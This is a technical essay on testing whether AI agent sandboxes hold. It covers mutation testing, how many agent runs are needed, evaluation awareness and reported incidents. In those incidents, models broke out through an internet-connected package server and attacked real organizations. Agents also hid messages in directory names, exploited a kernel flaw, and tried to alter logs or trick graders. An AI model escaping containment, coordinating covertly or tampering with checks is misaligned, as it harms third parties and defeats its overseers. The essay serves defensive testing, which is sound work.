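Security certification offers a model for stating what the tests exercise. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, a developer submits evidence about the *coverage* and *depth* of its tests. Coverage concerns the interfaces through which users and other programs can reach the product's security functions, and depth concerns the internal parts that carry out those functions.

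The requirements increase over seven assurance levels. At level 2, the developer only has to show which tests correspond to which interfaces. From level 3, the tests have to include every interface, and the developer has to show that they exercise the product's main internal parts, called subsystems. Level 5 extends this to the smaller modules that make up the subsystems. Evaluators also repeat some of the developer's tests, run tests of their own, and look for vulnerabilities separately.

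For the company's sandbox, evidence of coverage would show that the suite tries the shell, install scripts and harness tools. Evidence of depth would show that it tests the firewall, the proxy and the system-call filter individually. The original suite would have had trouble showing depth, because probe 10 passed with or without the filter. However, neither requirement obliges the developer to remove a security function and show that a test then fails, so someone could have listed probe 10 as the test for the system-call filter and the mapping would have looked complete.

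## When the tester is an AI agent

All the company's probes are scripts. An AI agent told to get out of the sandbox may try something the script writers didn't think of. Anthropic observes that more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody wrote down. Such an agent might well have noticed the file-reading tool the scripted probe missed in Hickey's project.

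The company therefore runs an agent 20 times in its reference sandbox, and the agent never gets out. When probe 1 fails to connect, the tester can determine why from an exit code and a packet count. An agent can stay inside for many more reasons, most of them unrelated to the sandbox.

### Why an agent may stay inside

The safeguards may have held, but there are at least five other explanations:

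| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The agent refused | State that the owner has authorized the test, and count refusals separately |
| It lacked the skill | Run it on a copy with a weakness of similar difficulty |
| It ran out of time or tokens | Raise the limit, and record how much each run used |
| It wasn't inclined to try | Ask it to try, and check the logs to see whether it did |
| It recognized a test | Make the task realistic, and compare with a weak copy that looks the same |

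As with a scripted probe, the most useful control is to run the same agent on a copy of the sandbox with a known weakness. The tester has to keep the model version, instructions, tools and budget the same. If the agent escapes from the weak copy, the tester knows that none of the five explanations keeps it inside every time.

Suppose the company uses mutant 7, with its forgotten exception for port 8443, and the agent gets out in 4 of 20 runs. On mutant 9, which has no IPv6 rules, it never gets out. If the agent also fails to get out in 20 runs on the reference sandbox, that is some evidence that the sandbox has no exception like the one in mutant 7. It is no evidence about IPv6, because the agent would probably have failed to get out even if the IPv6 rules were missing.

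The tester also has to know that the weakness in the control can be exploited. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) provides a reference solution for every weakness planted in the SandboxEscapeBench containers, to prove that each one can be exploited. The live checks on the company's mutants serve the same purpose.

Until now the company has run only scripts in its mutants, because an agent might use the hole. For this control it has to run an agent in one, so the outer firewall is no longer enough. The experiment needs an outer sandbox that can contain the agent by itself, without relying on the inner one.

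Refusals and unfinished runs should count as "unable to determine". If the agent refuses in 6 of the 20 runs on the reference sandbox, only the other 14 can provide evidence about the safeguards. A run that stops at its token limit (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes) shows only that the agent hadn't escaped by then. That is weak evidence of containment if the company's agents normally work for hours and the test allowed ten minutes.

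The logs help in judging whether the agent was inclined to try to break containment. If the firewall rejected no packets during a run, the agent never tested the firewall, whatever it wrote in its final report. Even when an agent does try, its statement that it found nothing is weak evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an agentic search that missed a set of transcripts containing a further incident.

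### How many runs it takes

If an agent uses an open weakness with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The agent got out of mutant 7 in a fifth of the runs, so p is about 0.2. Five runs would all miss the weakness with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. For a 95% chance of detecting it, the probability that all n runs miss it, (1 − p)ⁿ, must be at most 0.05. The company therefore needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) runs, rounded up, which is 14.

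| Probability per run | Chance that five runs all miss | Runs for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

The company's 20 runs may be too few to reliably catch a weakness like mutant 7. They would be more than enough if each run had a 20% chance of catching it, but that estimate comes from only 20 runs, and its 95% Wilson interval is 8% to 42%. At 8%, all 20 runs would miss the weakness 19% of the time, and the company would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. It makes sense to plan with the lower limit.

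Changing the setup can be more efficient than adding runs. Suppose the agent tries to escape in half of its runs and succeeds in 40% of those attempts, so p, the chance of an escape per run, is again 0.2. If clearer instructions get it to try every time, p rises to 0.4 and six runs are enough.

The formula can also give an upper limit on p when an agent never gets out. For 300 runs, setting (1 − p)³⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a limit of about 1%, because with any higher p, the chance of seeing no escapes would be below 5%. (For n runs, the limit is roughly 3/n.) If the company starts 10,000 agents a month, a rate of 1% would mean about 100 breaches a month.

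That limit applies to how often this agent escapes under these conditions, not to the probability that the sandbox has a hole. The sandbox could have a large hole that the agent uses only once in 500 runs.

### Repeated runs of one model

All these figures depend on the runs being independent, and runs of a single model usually aren't. They share the same training and instructions and tend to start with the same ideas. If a model doesn't try IPv6 in the first run, it may still not have tried it after three hundred.

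Suppose an agent uses half of all possible weaknesses with probability 0.4 and never uses the other half. Its average p is 0.2, as before. For a weakness picked at random, the probability that all runs miss it is now

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ.

Five runs miss it 54% of the time instead of 33%, and 14 runs miss it 50% of the time instead of 4%. More runs never bring the figure below 50%. The example is extreme, but any variation in p between weaknesses raises the miss rate, because (1 − p)ⁿ is a convex function of p and its average is never lower than its value at the average p.

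*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on testing agents whose results vary, lists some more mundane reasons. A model provider may return a stored answer to a repeated request, or update the model halfway through the test. Rate limits can affect some runs and not others. Bhardwaj recommends varying the settings that control randomness, shuffling the order of the runs and finishing before the next likely update. These precautions are sensible, but they don't help if the model never comes up with a particular idea.

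For that, the company needs models from several developers, different instructions, and different tasks. Each run should also start in a fresh copy of the sandbox, since files left by one run could help or mislead the agent in the next. The report should give the number of setups as well as the number of runs. If 300 runs consist of ten runs in each of 30 setups, and the ten always have the same result, the company has only 30 independent observations. Zero escapes would then be consistent with an escape rate of nearly 10%.

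### What Siren measures

A p of 0.2 is realistic for an agent that has other work to do, even when its sandbox has an open hole. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before deployment. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish.

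Anthropic's Siren test has 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). The instructions never tell the model that it may leave the sandbox. Six models took the test without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the weakened sandboxes all run inside a hardened outer one.

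All of the sandboxes were weak, but recent models reached outside them in only a fifth to a third of cases. When a model stayed inside, that did not show the sandbox was secure.

Bayes' rule shows how little one quiet run should change anybody's mind. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its sandbox has a certain hole, and its agent would use that hole with probability 0.2. After one quiet run, the chance that the hole exists is

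(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%.

After 14 independent quiet runs it is 4%.

The Siren rates are only a rough guide to what p might be elsewhere. They are averages over scenarios designed to be tempting, and 杨 notes that they count failed attempts to reach outside as well as successful ones. Anthropic doesn't present them as frequencies in real use. Siren's designers also know where the holes are and want to learn what the model does, whereas a company uses a containment suite to learn whether there are holes. A model could do very well on Siren even if the company's containment suite is useless.

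A tester who wants to find holes should count every time the agent gets out, even if it does no harm afterward. Siren also measures *misaligned use*, in which a model uses outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of its task allows. Faisal gives rates of 0.6% to 1.6% for the newest models, far below the rates for reaching outside. At those rates, an oracle that checked only for misaligned use would need 186 to 498 runs for a 95% chance of detecting an open sandbox.

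O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made the model up to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. A company should use such instructions in its products, but they also make the agent worse at finding holes. If they cut p from 20% to 0.8%, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of detection rises from 14 to 373. The company should leave the instructions out when it is looking for holes and include them when it wants to estimate how its deployed agents will behave.

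### Agents that recognize a test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, and such suspicions are common. 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites an audit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the evaluation company Apollo Research. In 41.1% of samples, the model voiced a suspicion that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for its predecessor.

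A model may say it suspects a test without changing what it does, or suspect one without saying so, so Anthropic looks for signs of suspicion inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) is a critical essay on the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's transcripts from an automated audit, a judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. For Claude Opus 5.5 the figure was 36%. The essay's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behavior. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, warned in its review of Anthropic's risk report on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 that such awareness may have weakened the results of the alignment assessment.

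An agent that suspects it is being tested may stay in the sandbox because it expects someone to be watching, which produces a false pass. It may also become bolder because it thinks nothing around it is real. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 40% of its runs and never leaves the sandbox in those, but leaves in a third of the rest. The test will measure an escape rate of 20%, but if the agent never suspects a test in deployment, it will leave in 33% of runs there.

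Realistic tasks reduce test awareness but don't eliminate it. 新智元 also reports on an evaluation in which a DeepSeek model showed awareness of being tested in 77% to 95% of cases when the test contained an obvious safety conflict, and in 25% to 67% when the task looked like ordinary engineering or research.

A weakened copy of the reference sandbox is a good control if the agent can't tell the two apart until it finds the weakness. Any suspicion raised by the task or the surroundings should then affect the agent's behavior equally in both. The weakness shouldn't look planted. A stray firewall exception could be an ordinary mistake, but a file called "admin_password" just outside the workspace invites suspicion. If the agent ignores the file because it suspects a test, the tester may wrongly conclude that the agent can't find such weaknesses.

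When the company only wants to find holes in the containment, it can tell the agent that the test is authorized and that its job is to get out. The agent may still refuse or fail, but it has no reason to hide what it would do. The resulting escape rate doesn't measure what an agent would do during ordinary work, so the company needs a separate trial to learn that.

### When is a mutant killed if the results vary?

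Mutation testing normally assumes that a probe gives the same result each time it runs on the same sandbox. If an agent replaces the probes and uses each of the company's 21 real weaknesses with probability 0.2 in each run, the expected mutation score is 20% with one run per mutant and 96% with 14. An agent's score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the number of runs per mutant.

AgentAssay offers a definition for such cases. Bhardwaj designed it to check whether a change has made an agent worse at its job, such as sending support tickets to the right department. It runs each scenario many times and calculates a Wilson interval for the pass rate. The scenario passes if the whole interval is at or above a chosen threshold, fails if all of it is below, and is inconclusive otherwise. If the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, the result is inconclusive after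 100 runs, because the interval starts at 83%. After 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85%, and the scenario passes.

A mutant is killed if at least one of these conditions holds in at least one scenario:

- The verdict differs from the verdict on the original.
- The pass rates differ by at least a set minimum, and the difference is statistically significant.
- The distribution of the outputs, or of some feature of the agent's behavior such as its choice of tools, differs significantly.

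AgentAssay creates mutants by altering the agent. Its twelve operators fall into four classes, which change the agent's instructions (for instance by dropping one), its tools, the underlying model, or the context it receives. To test a containment suite, the company would instead keep the agent unchanged and use its own list of sandbox mutants.

A containment test suite would also have to tighten AgentAssay's definition of a kill. The formal rule counts any change of verdict, but a verdict can slip from "pass" to "inconclusive" by chance. The rule also counts a change in the agent's behavior, which is too generous for containment. An agent might merely take longer in the weakened sandbox, and that would count as a kill even though no test failed and nobody learned of the weakness. AgentAssay also presumes that a mutant is equivalent to the original if enough runs show no significant difference.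 This excludes mutants because they survived, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that it could inflate the score.

Containment tests can use a simpler rule. A correct sandbox lets nothing out, so one escape recorded in the outside host's log is enough to kill a mutant, provided the agent never escaped the reference sandbox.

Comparing rates is much less sensitive. Suppose the agent stays inside the reference sandbox in all of 14 runs, and the tester compares these with 14 runs on a mutant using Fisher's exact test, one of the standard tests that AgentAssay uses. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if the agent escapes the mutant in at least five runs. With p at 0.2, this happens 13% of the time, whereas at least one escape happens 96% of the time.

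### False alarms over many mutants

The simpler rule requires an oracle that never reports an escape that didn't happen. A log of random numbers arriving at an outside host comes close to meeting this requirement. A language model that judges from transcripts whether the agent "got out" does not come close, and neither does a significance test. At the 5% level, a significance test gives a false alarm in up to one in 20 comparisons where nothing has changed.

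Such errors add up quickly. If the company makes one comparison for each of 21 mutants, and the suite can't detect any of them, the chance of at least one false kill is

1 − 0.95²¹ = 66%.

If it tests each mutant in ten scenarios and counts a difference in any of them, each mutant has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of a false kill. A worthless suite would then get a mutation score of about 40%. (Both figures assume independent comparisons with a false alarm rate of exactly 5%.)

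The usual remedy is the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It sorts m comparisons by their p-values, which measure how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if nothing had changed. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. AgentAssay applies the correction across the scenarios in a suite, but its definition of a killed mutant doesn't include a correction across mutants, which the company would also need.

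With 21 mutants, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0024, so the agent would have to escape from a mutant in eight of 14 runs instead of five. The company would avoid false kills but miss more real ones. It is better to improve the oracle so that a single escape is convincing.

AgentAssay's experiments don't yet show how well its definition works. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models and three kinds of task, at a total cost of $227, but reported no mutation score. Pass rates stayed at 100%, so a pass-or-fail test had no drop to detect. Comparing behavior, including tool use, length and cost, did reveal differences. The paper gives this comparison's detection rate as 86% in one place and 79% in another, but neither number shows that the method finds faults, because Bhardwaj planted no faults in these runs. Experiments with deliberately worsened agents are still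 in preparation.

AgentAssay can check the evidence after each run and stop once it is clear, which took 22 runs on average instead of a fixed 100. A containment tester can use even fewer runs by stopping at the first confirmed escape. With p at 0.2 and a limit of 14 runs, this takes 4.8 runs per mutant on average.

### Choosing between scripts and agents

Scripted probes are the right tool for everything in the safeguard table. They take almost no effort to repeat, so the company can run them after every configuration change. If a script detects a weakness once, it will normally detect it every time. Scripted probes are also better for computing a mutation score, because the score then depends on the suite rather than on how often the tester tried.

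Running agents on all the mutants would be expensive. Bhardwaj puts a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, so 14 runs on each of 21 mutants would cost between $1,470 and $4,410. Stopping each mutant's runs at the first escape would cut this by about two-thirds if p were 0.2 for every mutant. The scripted suite tests the same mutants in about an hour. A few mutants are enough for the agent's control runs, as long as they include at least one for each safeguard the company wants to draw a conclusion about.

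Agents are worth the money when the company doesn't know what to look for, such as before a first launch or after a design change like adding a tool that runs outside the sandbox. They are also worth it when a more capable model comes out, since it may find a route that earlier models missed. The company should repeat the control runs with each new model, because the old values of p no longer apply.

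When an agent gets out, the tester should turn its route into a scripted probe and a new mutant. A script can check every day that the repair still holds, whereas an agent that finds the hole in one run out of five would usually miss it if it reopened.

If the company replaced its scripts with agents, its knowledge of its own safeguards would depend on chance variation in a model's behavior. Relying on scripts alone would also leave gaps, because a script repeats the same tests however many times it runs, and will miss the same weaknesses each time. More runs of an agent can reveal a weakness that it exploits only rarely.

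## Testing the environment that will actually run

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that sandboxes it had believed to be offline were connected to the internet. The sandboxes belonged to Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic used them for exercises in which a model must break into a simulated network and find hidden text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had instead gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

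Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found six in which it had attacked a real system, the earliest from April. The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that it did until the review. Anthropic began the review two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the problem.

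In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a set its first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which brings the total to seven runs. The first known case came about six months before anyone noticed that an environment was open. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

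Other companies had used Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported that a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment had let OpenAI's models access the internet, where one exploited a real website. Willison's (2026) running list of such incidents includes similar confirmations from Meta in August and Google in September.

The accounts differ on how far the fault extended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. A tester who doesn't know which account is right has to check every scenario.

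### One outbound probe would have failed

Anthropic says that validating every internet path before the runs and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped. The validation could have been a single outbound probe. Before the agent starts, a script on each machine the agent can use tries to send a random number to an outside host that the tester controls. If the number arrives, the agent doesn't start.

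The machines had live internet access, so the number would have arrived within seconds. The tester wouldn't have needed to know why the connection was open. But the script has to run on the machines that the agent will use, because a correctly configured copy would have passed the same test.

Waiting for the agents to reveal the problem is far less efficient. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If every simulation had an open connection and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident, it would take about 30,000 simulations to have a 95% chance of at least one incident, and someone would still have to notice it.

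Irregular also explains that log monitoring is hard in these exercises because the models are supposed to attack things, so most monitoring tools flag their legitimate actions too. This is a problem for a monitor that has to judge whether an action is harmful. In an environment that should be offline, the monitor can simply raise an alarm at any connection to the outside, whatever its purpose.

Such a rule also doesn't depend on what the model believes. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, those that review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the case Anthropic considers most worrying, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

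None of the accounts from Anthropic, Irregular, OpenAI or the UK's AISI describes a containment suite that ran beforehand and passed. These cases are therefore evidence of missing or misplaced checks, but not much evidence of how often a weak suite gives a false pass.

Irregular's name check is the closest example of a false pass. The firm normally makes sure that a fictional company in an exercise doesn't share its name with a real one, but in one scenario it missed a little-known website, which several models then attacked. Looking up the name on the public internet just before each run would probably have revealed the match. Irregular now recommends repeating this check continuously, because people keep registering new domains.

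An outbound probe to the tester's own host would not have caught every recent case. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) attributes an incident with Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to an overly permissive allowlist. If the tester's host wasn't on that list, the environment would have blocked the probe and the test would have passed. To find the fault, a tester would have to compare the list in force with the hosts the task needs and investigate every extra one. The company's suite missed an extra host on the proxy's list for the same reason.

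### OpenAI and a flaw nobody knew about

A different kind of incident prompted Anthropic's review. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The models ran in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software from a package server that OpenAI ran and that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents found previously unknown flaws in the server and got out through it.

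A suite built from known weaknesses would probably not reveal this. The firewall correctly rejected direct connections, and the policy allowed connections to the package server, so every probe could have returned a correct pass.

A tester can still test for the effects of an unknown flaw in a permitted service by creating a mutant in which the package server forwards every request it receives. If a request to an outside host gets through, containment depends on that one program having no flaws. OpenAI's agents reached arbitrary internet addresses through the server, so apparently nothing else limited where it could connect.

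The company's sandbox has the same problem. In mutant 13, the proxy forwards requests for unlisted hosts and nothing else stops them. The suite kills this mutant, so the tests are fine, but the company could add a backup firewall outside the proxy that lets the proxy connect only to the listed hosts.

Ordinary probes could have found two other weaknesses in OpenAI's environment:

- Agents in separate sandboxes began leaving each other messages on the package server in May. They didn't need a flaw for this, because OpenAI had given the sandboxes a shared login that allowed them to write files there. A test with two sandboxes would have exposed it. One tries to leave a marker on each shared service, the other looks for it, and the test fails if the marker turns up.
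- On July 19, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to gain more access inside OpenAI's systems. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding the server earlier that month without patching this flaw, which was already weeks old. Comparing the kernel version with a list of published flaws would have caught it.

The repair in early July also shows why testers should rerun more than the test for the latest flaw after fixing it. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on July 5, blocked the known route and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. A test that replayed the old flaw that day would have passed, but on July 8 agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

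The test with two sandboxes would probably have failed that day, but only if it was broad enough. The agents could no longer leave messages the old way, so they put them in directory names. A probe that tried only to leave a file might have passed.

An alert is also of little use if people can dismiss it. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and said there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that another team had already seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realize how significant this was.

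### When internet access is deliberate

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a sandbox that worked as configured. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, with internet access enabled so that the agents could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organizations. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent broke out of the sandbox.

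An outbound probe would not have revealed the gap, because the internet connection was supposed to work. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but, as OpenAI points out, they didn't explain how the agents could and could not use the internet.

In a safeguard table, "agents use the internet only to download tools" would be an aim with no safeguard beside it. A better probe can't fix that, so AISI has to change the sandbox first. It is now building finer network controls, which it already used in its other evaluations. Once they exist, a tester can check, for instance, that downloading a permitted tool succeeds and that sending data to the tester's host fails.

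Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to state the limits in every prompt, and to word them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. This avoids telling the model something false if the configuration is wrong. But an instruction doesn't block anything, so it shouldn't count as a safeguard in the table.

Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers have it, and a model without it may seem less dangerous than it would be in their hands. This is a good argument for some evaluations, but it doesn't excuse the open connections in Irregular's own environments, which Anthropic and OpenAI expected to be offline. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), a security expert says that keeping models off the internet during a test is a matter of "basic control measures".

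Semafor also reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the firm has given few details about its fixes.

Allowing internet access makes testing harder. In an offline sandbox, every attempt to reach an outside address should fail, whereas a partly open sandbox needs probes for each permitted use and each forbidden one. If nobody has time to write those probes, that is a reason to keep the sandbox offline.

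### Reviews since August

Most of this evidence comes from the organizations involved, but outsiders have begun to examine it. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers what the agents did and why, but is not an audit of the sandbox.

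In September, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would get the same access to internal systems as employees.

METR's October 20 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate from that investigation. It assesses a section of an August risk report and is based on that report alone. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. Irregular has announced a white paper on running cybersecurity evaluations safely, and OpenAI plans to contribute to it.

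Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases that the company considers much less severe than the earlier incidents. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. As in AISI's case, a probe that only tested whether the internet was reachable would not have caught them.

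### Probing at start-up

The company has so far tested its reference sandbox, but its agents work in copies of it on other machines. Each copy could have a fault that the reference sandbox lacks. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the rules for outside evaluators include verifying the configuration before every evaluation. The company can do this whenever it starts an agent:

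1. A launcher, which is a program outside the sandbox, starts the container with the image, policy and user account that the agent will have.
2. The launcher runs a short set of probes inside it, with their companion checks.
3. It starts the agent only if every probe passes. "Unable to determine" also stops the launch.
4. It repeats the most important probes while the agent works.

The set of probes run each time an agent starts has to be short. If the company starts 10,000 agents a month, a ten-second check uses 28 hours of machine time, while a two-minute suite would use 333 hours. One or two probes for each safeguard are enough at this stage, since the full suite has already run on the same configuration. The probes should include outbound connection attempts over both IPv4 and IPv6.

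The fourth step matters because a probe at the start is evidence only about the first minute, and agents can run for much longer. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If the launcher repeats the outbound probes every ten minutes, a connection of a kind they cover can stay open for at most about ten minutes before someone knows.

The company should use at least two outside hosts, with different providers. Many corporate networks block websites that are new or unknown. If such a filter blocked the company's only test host, the probe would pass even though the agent could reach the rest of the internet.

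When a company uses a sandbox run by another firm, both need to share a list of expected test results. Anthropic attributes the open connection partly to a misunderstanding with Irregular. An entry such as "connection to an outside host: refused" is hard to misunderstand, and the company can ask to see the result for each run.

Some checks concern the task rather than the sandbox. OpenAI's evaluation included 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Agents seem more likely to look for a way around the limits when a task appears impossible, so Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm that each task has a solution.

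### Changes that make an earlier result out of date

A sandbox that passed its tests in March may be different by June, even if nobody decided to change its security. Engineers call this gradual departure from a tested configuration *drift*. OpenAI warns in its technical report that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Each change might look harmless to a reviewer, so the company should compare the current configuration with the last one it tested rather than with yesterday's.

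| Change | What could go wrong | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The new version has system calls that the filter doesn't cover | Probes and mutants for the filter, and a check for published flaws |
| Container image | A program that a probe needs is missing, or commands run as root | The full suite and all mutants |
| Policy | A new exception opens a path, or a new rule hides the loss of an old one | The full suite, and mutants of every safeguard that can stop the same attempts |
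| Supplier | The new supplier's network has different defaults | The full suite and all mutants, in the supplier's environment |
| Model | The new model finds routes that earlier ones missed | Trials with agents, including the control runs |
| Task | A fictional name now belongs to a real organization | The name lookup |

A new model can change which risks are acceptable, even though it doesn't change what a scripted probe finds. AISI had judged open internet access safe enough with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. The company should therefore keep a list of the gaps it has knowingly accepted and review it whenever it adopts a new model.

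To detect changes, the launcher can store the kernel version, the model name, and hashes of the container image, the policy files and the test suite with each test result. At start-up it compares these with the current values, and if any differ, the old result no longer applies. This comparison won't reveal a change in a supplier's network, because the company has no file to hash, or a firewall that never loaded its policy file. The start-up probes are meant to catch these faults.

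A change can weaken the tests without making any of them fail, so rerunning the suite alone is not always enough. For instance, if the company had sent all web traffic through its proxy, its original suite would have stopped detecting three mutants, although every probe would still have passed. Only rerunning the mutants reveals such a loss. With the ten held-out mutants added, the company has 31 real weaknesses to test, which takes about an hour and a half at three minutes each.

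### Protecting the suite from alteration

A failing probe can hold up a release, and the quickest way to get rid of the failure is to edit the probe. An engineer might, with no bad intent, add "timed out" to the results that count as a refusal. The company should therefore freeze the suite after each approved change and record its hash somewhere that the people who edit the tests can't write to. The launcher should run the suite only if its hash matches the recorded one.

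A hash shows that someone changed the suite but not whether the change was an improvement, so each edit needs a second person's approval and a new run of the mutants. If the edit weakened a probe, a mutant that the suite used to kill may now survive.

Agents may also interfere with tests. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs so that automatic graders wouldn't notice they had cheated. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that the graders and monitors used. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, describes efforts over several days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. These agents wanted a better score on their tasks and weren't trying to defeat a containment test. But a test that can stop an agent's run also stands between the agent and its goal, so the company should take some precautions:

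- The suite, its expected results and its hash stay outside the sandbox.
- Each probe brings its own copy of the programs it uses, because the agent may have changed the ones in the container.
- The results go to a machine that the agent can't write to.
- The agent's account and credentials give it no control over the firewall, the proxy or the launcher.

A coding agent's containment suite should also be in a separate repository to which the agent has no write access. The company probably keeps the suite on the same code host as its other software, where the agent works every day, and an agent asked to fix a failing build might edit a probe simply because it is one of the failing tests. The company can check the restriction with another probe, which tries to change a file in that repository with the agent's own login and should be refused.
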